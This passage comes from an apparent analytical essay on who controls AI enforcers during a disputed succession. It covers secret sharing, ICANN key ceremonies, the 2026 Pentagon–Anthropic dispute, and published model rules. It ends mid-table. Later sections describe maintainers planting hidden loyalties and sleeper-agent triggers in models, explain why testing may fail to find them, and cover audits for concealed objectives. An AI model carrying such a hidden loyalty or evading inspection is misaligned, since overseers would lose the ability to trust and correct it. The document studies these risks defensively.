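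The voting rule favours the president, who resumes office with the support of only 34 of 100 senators if everybody votes, or with no vote at all if Congress never holds one. The amendment gives command to the vice president during the wait, but the vice president loses if Congress fails to decide and so has good reason to let it meet. The vice president would instead be tempted to keep the president's supporters away, because the Congressional Research Service interprets the threshold as two thirds of the members present and voting. Enforcers that required two thirds of all members would remove that temptation, but absences caused by illness or bad weather could then help the president.

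A president who loses the vote can declare recovery again any number of times. If each round took 27 days, there would be about 13 in a year. An acting president with a 90 per cent chance of keeping a two-thirds majority each time would have only a 25 per cent chance of winning all 13 votes. A limit on repeat claims would stop this but could also shut out a ruler who really had recovered.

Section 4 requires the vice president, so nobody can use it if the post is vacant or the vice president is also ill. Congress may create another body to replace the Cabinet in the procedure, but it cannot replace the vice president, and a president could veto the law creating that body. Under a similar rule, a world ruler who feared removal could leave the deputy's post empty.

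### Splitting a code so that nobody holds it

One person's code is easy to steal or lose. Gronlund and her colleagues have proposed requiring two officials in the line of succession to approve any American nuclear launch, so that one person's code would not be enough. Russia seems to have moved in that direction after the coup. Time's *Where Is the Football* reported in 1992 that Boris Yeltsin's terminal worked only together with a second one, controlled by the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had led the air force during the coup. A third terminal, usually kept in the Defence Ministry, could replace either of them. If that is accurate, any two of the three terminals were enough, and the ministry normally had two.

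The simplest form of shared control requires several people to type in separate passwords, but a machine then has to store something to check each password against. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a neater method, which hides the code in a curve and gives each holder one point on it. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. For any three of seven holders to be able to recover the code, the curve has to be a parabola.

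A tiny example shows how it works. Let the code be 7, and let all numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again at 0, like the hours on an eleven-hour clock. The ruler picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The code is the value of the curve at *x* = 0. The first three holders get *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 21 and *f*(3) = 34, which are 1, 10 and 1 on this clock. The other four get the next four points. For any parabola, the value at 0 is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that is 3 − 30 + 1 = −26, and adding 33, which is three full turns of the clock, gives the code, 7.

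Suppose holders 1 and 2 conspire without a third. They can work out that the code equals the third share plus 6, but that share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each would give a different code. All eleven codes remain equally likely, so the pair know no more about the code than a stranger does, and no computer, however powerful, can help them. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess.

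Once three holders have combined their shares, however, anyone who sees the resulting code can give orders alone from then on. The holders therefore need a sealed device that combines the shares, carries out the one approved task and erases the code.

Replacing a holder is also difficult, because the person leaving may keep a copy of the share. The ruler can draw a new random curve through the same code and hand out seven new shares. An old share then won't work with new ones, but three old shares still recover the code. Either former holders must destroy their shares, which nobody can verify, or the enforcers must switch to a new code.

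### The key to the internet's address book

The largest public experiment in shared control protects the Domain Name System, which converts the names of websites into numerical addresses. Computers use a chain of digital signatures to check that these addresses are genuine, and the whole chain depends on one master key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps that key in secure devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. People normally gather at one of the sites every three months for a ceremony in which a device uses the key to sign three months' worth of material.

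Each site has seven Crypto Officers from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organizations and have no ties to ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level list of addresses. Slides from RIPE (2020) describe the physical arrangements. Each officer has a smart card in a deposit box inside a safe, and takes home the key to that box. A different person controls the safe that holds the device, and two more have to open the room together. Misusing the device would therefore require both three officers and help from the staff.

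Another seven people hold shares for rebuilding the key from a backup if the devices fail. The original design required five of the seven shares. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has served since 2010. 17 of the 21 posts have changed hands, and 12 people are in reserve. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky held a recovery share until he died in 2021, and David Lawrence replaced him in 2022. If the devices had failed in between, the other six shares would have been enough to rebuild the key.

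The key itself is also replaced, and the old key's signature in effect designates the new one. ICANN switched to a new key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The new key had been public since January 2025, 21 months before the switch. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many computers accept the new key automatically because they have been receiving it for some time with the old key's signature on it.

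AI enforcers could learn to accept a new ruler's code in the same way, but the method has weaknesses that would matter more for them. Both keys work from the time computers accept the new one until they discard the old one. This is harmless while ICANN controls both, but if a ruler and an heir held one each, the heir could start giving orders early, and the crown prince problem would return. A machine switched off throughout the display period would miss the change and keep obeying the old code. Anyone who stole the old key could also use it to introduce a false heir, although the long display would give others time to notice. ICANN's own switch went as planned, though it reportedly affected some systems.

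### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose seven people share authority over a world government's enforcers. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being absent when needed and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of colluding with a plotter. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least *k* of them are present is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to 7, of

C(7, *i*) × 0.9^*i* × 0.1^(7 − *i*),

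where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from seven. For a threshold of five, this is 0.124 + 0.372 + 0.478, or 97.4 per cent. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the chance that at least *k* of them collude.

| Approvals needed | Quorum present | Colluding quorum exists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.02% |

Raising the threshold from three of seven holders to five makes a colluding quorum about 146 times less likely, but one attempt to meet in 39 fails. A failed meeting does little harm if the holders can meet again the next day. A successful conspiracy may never end, because nobody could take the enforcers back from the people who had captured them. If the risk of collusion arises anew each year, a three-of-seven system is more likely than not to be captured by colluding holders within 27 years, while a five-of-seven system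 has a 16 per cent chance of being captured within a thousand years. A threshold of three also lets two separate groups of three holders give opposite orders.

All of this depends on the holders acting independently, but in 2020 the pandemic stopped nearly all the internet's key holders from travelling at once. ICANN had scheduled a ceremony in Virginia for 23 April. Only three of the seven officers for that site lived in the United States, and relying on those three would have left no margin for illness. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warns that without new signatures the checks would start to fail in July, with a high risk of widespread outages.

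ICANN moved the key signing ceremony to California, within driving distance of its headquarters. According to Domain Incite, the officers for that site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, and four of them mailed in their keys. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how different staff members looked after these keys, and how only seven people were to be in the secure facility while the officers took part by video. ICANN planned to sign nine months of material instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year. It noted that spreading the officers around the world normally reduces risk but had caused the difficulty this time.

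An earlier version of the plan included drilling open the officers' deposit boxes if necessary. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN tried to limit the damage with an outside auditor, a live stream and a chance for the absent officers to object. But during the emergency, one organization's employees held the outsiders' credentials, which the rules normally forbid.

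A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Each holder's risk stays at 10 per cent, but half of it now comes from a single event, with a 5 per cent chance, that affects all seven holders together. For absence, the event might be an epidemic, and for collusion, it might be a plotter's threat against every holder's family.

| Approvals needed | Quorum present | Colluding quorum exists |
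|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 95.0% | 5.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 of 7 | 94.6% | 5.0% |

Each holder is as reliable as before, but the risk that a quorum will collude under a five-of-seven rule has risen from 0.02 per cent to 5 per cent. The choice of threshold now makes almost no difference. Even requiring all seven holders to agree would leave the risk at 5 per cent, because the event affects all of them.

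The internet's current key holders get much of their independence from living under different governments. IANA lists the 21 of them under 17 country codes, so no single police force could arrest them all. Under a world government, whoever controlled the enforcers could arrest every holder, wherever they lived. The holders would therefore need the same protection from arrest as electors.

### Who appoints the holders, and who counts

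Even honest holders die and must be replaced, so a ruler who appoints the replacements can slowly capture a quorum. If each of seven holders serves for seven years, about one place falls vacant every year, and after five years the ruler has named about five of the seven without threatening anybody. ICANN's arrangement has a milder form of this weakness. Its employees cannot be Crypto Officers, but IANA, which manages the key, also receives the applications for the role.

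The holders could instead choose their own successors, with five votes needed to approve each new member. A group could then stay loyal or corrupt for centuries. If three holders died together, the remaining four could not approve a replacement. They would need an emergency rule that let a smaller number act, but this would give a plotter with three friends on the panel a reason to kill the other three. Outside electors would avoid these problems but face the same pressures as cardinals and the Assembly of Experts.

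Someone also has to write the emergency rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate instructions for missing officers, a stolen key and a lost key. On 6 April 2020, ten days before ICANN's board approved the pandemic plan, an internal ICANN committee revised the governing document to allow a ceremony without the usual outsiders. The committee had good reason, and ICANN consulted the officers, but no rule required a public consultation. In principle, a committee with this power could also waive the presence of the three outsiders when there is no emergency.

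Computer owners, along with ICANN's committee, help restrain ICANN. The master key matters only because the owners of millions of computers have set their machines to trust it, and they could choose another key if ICANN abused this one. Anyone who runs the right software can defect in this way. AI enforcers would have no such owners unless a world government deliberately spread control over them among many people.

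Secret sharing offers some protection against a change of rules, since no software update can recover a code from two shares when the code was split to require three. But an AI enforcer can make an arrest without a secret code. Its program only has to classify the order as valid, and that program sets the number of approvals required. Anyone who can edit the program could lower that number from five to one, or delete the check so that no approval is needed. The program could require five approvals for any change to itself, but that would not stop engineers who can replace the whole program.

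## The people who build and update the enforcers

The people who can replace the AI enforcers' programs can defect even if the enforcers never do. Maintainers, who may be people or other AI systems, have to train the enforcers, run their data centres, install new versions and repair the robots. In a disputed succession, they could refuse to serve a claimant. In 2026 the American government and one of its AI suppliers fought over a much smaller version of this power to refuse.

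### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

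On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He threatened otherwise to either exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the exclusion and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

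The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump allowed up to six months to phase it out and threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help. A ruler who falls out with the enforcers' maintainers might likewise depend on them for months.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified this as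 the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer on the "very real prospect of new red lines". The best part of this case is that the armed forces, unlike a supplier, answer to elected officials, which is true even if nobody acts in bad faith.

Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions, and told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government that distrusted the model could stop buying it.

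Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Lin overturned the exclusion under the narrower law. She ruled that the government had punished the company for criticizing it and had no reason to expect sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed this law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions.

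Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case against the Pentagon (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

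### What the supplier could have done

The lawsuits also showed how little power an AI system's maker can have over the system after delivering it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model running on military systems, or see what its users typed. The two restrictions were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic can change a deployed model only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

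In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and the government then argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. Katsas thought the risk was enough, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

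If a world government's suppliers had equally little access, openly refusing to provide updates would take effect slowly. A ruler might die a week after an update, and the enforcers' behaviour would then stay fixed for months. The Moscow coup of 1991 lasted three days, and Iran's electors needed less than a week to vote twice in 2026. Withholding the next version would have been too late in both cases. But suppliers who had hidden something in the current version before the ruler died would not need to do anything more.

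### A memorandum on the chain of command

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits continued, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers mostly see this rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

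Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that none can materially modify such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The section suggests "contractual clauses or other means", but a contract can only take away a supplier's right to interfere, and whoever trains the next version would still be able to do so. To remove that capability, an agency would have to train its own models, which the memorandum allows in some cases, or test every new version well enough to find anything hidden in it.

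The rule covers companies and adversaries, but not the government's own engineers or the officials who direct them. It also leaves open who approves a modification on the federal government's behalf. That hardly matters while everyone agrees who is president. If two people claimed the office, each could approve a change that made the systems obey only that claimant. The supplier would then have to decide whose approval counted, and therefore who commanded the systems, even though the rule was meant to keep suppliers out of military decisions.

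Section 6(e) defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". "Succession" here seems to mean the line from the president down to the person carrying out the order, rather than the replacement of one president by the next. The definition resembles office authorization, because the commander must be properly designated and the objective lawful, but it contains no test for either condition. Human officers can use their judgement, but AI enforcers given only this sentence would need somebody to tell them which claimant was properly designated. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, which may be more specific.

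Section 3(a) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so it does little to guarantee that anyone will have a chance to refuse. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December.

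### One headquarters for the robots

Hegseth also plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the army or navy, to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems in all the forces. Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations". The command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

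The leaders of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command project want to nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027 and start operating by 1 October, according to a memo obtained by Vincent and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. The approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned systems with industry. It is not yet clear how many of those systems the commander would direct in battle and how many would go to other commanders.

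Rival forces have often decided successions. Khrushchev could arrest Beria because the army did not answer to Beria's police. If one officer chose the robots, supervised their updates and gave them orders, a claimant to power would need to win over only that officer. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A single headquarters could still buy from several suppliers, but it would make it harder to keep one person from directing that much of the AI.

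### OpenAI's staff against its board

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and it named two interim replacements in three days. But by then most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. By 22 November Altman had his job back and three of those four directors had lost their seats.

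The staff could not overrule the board, but they could quit and leave it with a company that had no one to run it. As with the soldiers in Singh's coups, each person who signed made it safer for the next to do so. Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft's offer protected people from unemployment. Many had a financial reason to sign as well, since they hoped to sell shares that would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. The episode is therefore weak evidence that maintainers would resist a usurper at real risk to themselves. Under a world government, a maintainer who resigned would have no comparable employer to join.

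AI was already doing much of this kind of work by late 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes that figure from a securities filing. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, under human supervision. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed about 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

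If 95 per cent of a laboratory's staff walk out and AI keeps doing a share *a* of the work, the share that still gets done is *a* + 0.05(1 − *a*). That is 5 per cent with no AI, about 30 per cent if *a* is 26 per cent, and just over 90 per cent if *a* is 90 per cent.

The last of these figures makes the staff look less important than they were in 2026. Engineers still direct and review the code, so AI systems that write 90 per cent of it do less than 90 per cent of the work. The remaining tasks may also be ones that everything else depends on. OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing code that serves models to users, which is close to what hosting the enforcers would involve. A walkout could therefore still have stopped a laboratory in late 2026. But as the number of indispensable staff falls, a ruler has fewer people to bribe or threaten.

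If AI systems did all the work, only they could refuse to do it. Whether they would refuse depends on their training and on the rules their developers wrote for their conduct. If OpenAI's workers had been AI systems that obeyed the lawful board, its firing of Altman would have been final on the first evening.

### Loyalties that appear at a vacancy

A maintainer could give the enforcers a secret loyalty instead of refusing openly. Forethought compares such a system to a spy who serves an apparent master until the hidden one needs it. The head of an AI project could order an obedient AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into the one after. No other human would need to know. Researchers have already made small "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a particular trigger.

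A ruler's death would be a good moment for enforcers secretly loyal to someone else to act. While the ruler is alive, one act of disobedience could expose them, and the ruler could have them retrained. After the death, nobody has undisputed authority to order that. If the law were ambiguous and they decided in favour of their hidden master, their decision could look exactly like an honest reading of the law.

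Testing the enforcers' behaviour may not reveal the loyalty either. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of eight words, each chosen at random from a list of 2,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ such phrases. Inspectors who tried a billion a second for a thousand years would have about one chance in eight million of finding the right one. If the trigger is the ruler's death, inspectors could guess it more easily and fake the death as a test. But enforcers with cameras all over the world might detect the fake.

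Inspectors do better when they can examine how a model was made. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that have planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and do not admit to them when asked. An automated investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it.

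These results are encouraging, but the people who planted the behaviours wanted to learn about detection and were not trying to seize power. Inspectors of AI enforcers would also need to get the models and training data from the maintainers, the people they would have most reason to suspect.

The benefit of using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, depends on whether loyal enforcers will fight disloyal ones. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that the enforcers are compromised is 10 per cent. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the force, the chance that at least a third is compromised rises to 27 per cent, while the chance that a majority is compromised falls to 2.8 per cent. Three suppliers are therefore safer if the loyal enforcers will fight. If they do nothing in a crisis,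 a single supplier would be safer, because a third of the force could be enough to take power. Davidson warned that a tenth could be enough.

### Replaying August 1991 with engineers

Suppose the committee that detained Gorbachev in 1991 had faced a world government's AI enforcers, which obey whoever holds the office. The enforcers accept a false medical certificate and begin to obey Vice-President Yanayev. The committee now needs only the cooperation of the engineers who maintain the enforcers, and those engineers doubt the certificate.

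| Engineers' work | What they could do within three days | What they could do later |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing, unless they had hidden something in the current version | Build a version that rejects Yanayev |
| Hosting | Switch off the data centres | Keep them off, if they can hold the buildings |
| Updating | Install a version that obeys Gorbachev, if one exists | Refuse to install the committee's versions |
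| Repair | Very little | Let the robots wear out |

Only the hosting and updating staff could have stopped the attack on the parliament. The repair staff could have refused to fix the robots, but that would have taken years to disable enough of them. If 2 per cent of the robots broke down each month and nobody fixed them, half would still be working after 34 months.

The committee would also have known who the engineers were. Once the enforcers accepted Yanayev, he could have ordered them to occupy the data centres and arrest anyone who touched the switches, so the engineers might have had only minutes to act. A careful plotter would have detained or recruited the most important engineers beforehand, just as the KGB cut off Gorbachev's telephones before the announcement.

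Yeltsin's campaign would still have worked on the engineers, because they would have cared what their colleagues were doing. Government would again have depended on what Hume called "opinion", but only the opinion of a few hundred people.

The number of engineers needed to block an update depends on how the work is organized. If any five of 200 engineers can install it, at least 196 have to refuse. Even if each engineer independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the committee would fail to find five willing ones less than 3 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, about 95 per cent of the staff defeated the board because the rest could not have run the company. If every update needed the approval of 150 engineers, 51 could block it, but a dangerous fault would also be harder to fix quickly.

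### The case for a veto and the case against

A maintainers' veto would restore one of the checks lost when AI systems replace human soldiers. The Soviet generals who hesitated over Yanayev needed only enough doubt to delay, not proof that he was a usurper. Engineers could likewise delay a claimant with a stolen code or a forged will. A person who can only refuse also has less power than one who can give orders, and cannot use the enforcers to become ruler.

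The objection is that nobody chose the engineers to decide who rules. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who defends the Pentagon's position, makes the general point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement on Lin's ruling. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The objection is even stronger in a succession, because refusing to serve one of two claimants amounts to choosing the other. OpenAI's staff, who had a financial interest in the outcome, reversed a decision that the board had the right to make. Maintainers could do the same to a lawful heir they disliked, or sell their cooperation as the Praetorian Guard did.

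The veto would be easier to defend if its holders could not choose between the claimants. The rules could let a large majority of maintainers freeze the enforcers' response to every claimant for a week while a court or assembly decides. During that week, routine work such as guarding hospitals would continue, the enforcers would have to refuse any order to arrest maintainers, and no update could take effect.

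Even if a freeze applied equally to all claimants, it would favor whoever had human gunmen or already held the palace. Maintainers could also impose another freeze whenever they disliked the decision, unless the rules limited them to one. A patient ruler could also gain control of the veto through appointments before the succession, as with any quorum.

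## How AI systems respond to rival claims of authority

Office authorization requires AI enforcers to judge who rules lawfully, and no government has yet asked machines to do that. The closest evidence comes from the rules that AI companies write for their models and from a few experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on whom their models should obey and what the models should refuse, written mostly for chatbots and software agents.

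### Anthropic's rules on illegitimate power

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its AI model Claude, ranks those who can instruct Claude: Anthropic first, then businesses that build products on Claude, then users. But Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a human soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Anthropic reasons that past power grabs needed the help of many soldiers and officials, and that AI would remove this check unless it could refuse too.

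Anthropic suggests judging legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether the person acts openly. The Moscow committee of 1991, which lied about Gorbachev's health, would fail this test. It is harder to choose between the deputy with the signed paper and the chair with the council's vote, because they disagree about which process is fair. The test of checks might favour the chair, who answers to a council, even if the old ruler had lawfully chosen the deputy to rule alone. Claude might also refuse both, since anyone who commanded AI enforcers over the whole Earth would face very few checks.

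Anthropic also says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its chain of authority, for example by stealing the model, it should stop helping and become passive, but should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist a shutdown. Enforcers with this rule would stop obeying a thief once they had strong evidence of the theft. But Anthropic doesn't explain whether the chain also counts as compromised when two people sincerely claim to be the rightful leader. It also doesn't specify who could end the passive state.

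The ranking assumes that Anthropic is united. OpenAI was not in November 2023, when its board and most of its staff wanted different chief executives. Lawfare and Abiri both criticize the ranking for leaving ultimate authority with a company. In an ordinary country, a court could at least decide who runs that company, but the courts of a world government might be part of the dispute.

Abiri also objects that these rules may not apply to the models that matter most. Anthropic told Time magazine that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", and its introduction to the document limits it to mainline, general-access models. Abiri concludes that a model working for soldiers lacks the soldier's right to refuse. Anthropic's statement doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a military model could still have much the same values. But outsiders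 have no published text to check, and the limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon were terms in a contract. A ruler commissioning AI enforcers would have good reason to ask for a version that cannot refuse.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early for Anthropic to make that document hard to amend. Keeping rules easy to amend is sensible for a company that is still learning, but dangerous for AI enforcers, because a claimant who could change the definition of a lawful ruler during a dispute would win the dispute. The outcome also depends on who writes the definition. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model, and by Abiri's account only about half of the resulting text overlapped with the company's own. Enforcers trained on two such texts could choose different rulers from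 the same evidence.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions mainly by rank. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version that starts from five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

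In the 2025 text, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. This works for a customer who changes their mind, but two rival rulers would keep overriding each other. If the deputy ordered the chair's arrest at 9:00 and the chair cancelled the order at 9:01, the enforcers would obey the chair until the deputy spoke again. Each claimant would therefore try to have the enforcers do something irreversible before the other could cancel the order. When two root rules conflict, however, OpenAI tells the model to do nothing.

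Software outside the model, not the model itself, labels each message as coming from a developer or a user, and the label determines the message's rank. This amounts to credential authorization, since whoever controls the developer's account counts as the developer. A model would need a further rule to detect that the person using the account had just lost office. The root rules come only from OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the arrangement by saying that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries for everyone else. In a world government, whoever wrote the root rules would outrank every ruler the AI enforcers recognized.

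OpenAI's red lines, which the revision did not change, forbid the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance. A government that kept order through surveillance would probably violate them routinely, long before any succession, so it would need enforcers with different rules. OpenAI also insists that humanity should control how AI is used. This principle rules out a machine ruler, but it doesn't settle whether the deputy or the chair should rule, since both are human.

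OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new section on human oversight. Models should stay correctable and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that they should report evidence that someone has compromised the oversight. In a disputed succession, each claimant would say the other's orders compromised oversight, and a model might send its report to the person responsible for the compromise.

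In another new passage, OpenAI warns models against deciding for themselves what a person truly wants or which future a society ought to have. A model can help people think, but it should not treat its forecast of their decision as a decision they have already made. The passage is mainly about users, though OpenAI says the same approach should apply to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. Enforcers that followed it strictly could not install the chair just because they expected the council to confirm the vote next week.

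### Obeying the law over orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose law as another basis for obedience. They want developers to design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders even from the people they serve. The law would place duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to one master and will break the law on that person's behalf.

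A law-following enforcer would check each order against the law before carrying it out. If the law forbids killing prisoners, the enforcer can refuse an order to kill one without knowing who the ruler is. If a deputy who claims to be the ruler orders it to guard the palace, the decision is harder, because the order is lawful only if the claim is valid. Obedience to law would limit what either claimant could do during a dispute and make a wrong choice less deadly, but it would not settle which claimant the enforcers should obey.

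A court would normally decide whether the deputy has become the ruler. Suppose, though, that the highest court has nine seats, that four judges support each claimant, and that the ruler fills the empty seat. The deputy could appoint a ninth judge and win by five votes to four, but the appointment would be valid only if the deputy were already the ruler, which is the question before the court. Otherwise, the court would remain tied. A similar problem arose in 1378, when Pope Urban VI appointed new cardinals while his own election was disputed. Counting only the judges who held office before the vacancy would avoid this circularity, but the tie would remain, and a ruler who had packed the court earlier would benefit.

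Davidson suggests that the AI follow the ruling it predicts the highest court would make in good faith. This gives an answer even when the judges are tied, corrupt or dead, but it leaves the interpretation of the law to the model and the people who trained it. Models from different suppliers might also predict different rulings. If the law is so unclear that each of three suppliers' models has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the deputy, independently of the others, all three will agree only 28 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). In the other 72 per cent of cases, the enforcers split, and each side acts on its own reading of the law. Using a single interpreter for all the enforcers would prevent the split, but a plotter would then need to corrupt only one system.

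The proposal that AI enforcers follow the law works best where the law restrains the ruler. A world ruler who controlled the legislature could make nearly any order legal, including tyrannical ones, and the enforcers would then carry it out.

### Which requests for power models refuse

In *PowerBench*, an experiment from October 2026, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, measured how often models refuse to help people gain power.

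The researchers wrote 576 short user requests for help shifting power, and 192 control requests that don't involve shifting power but that models often decline for other reasons. They sent all the requests to each of 24 models, split evenly between American and Chinese developers.

| What the user asks for | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
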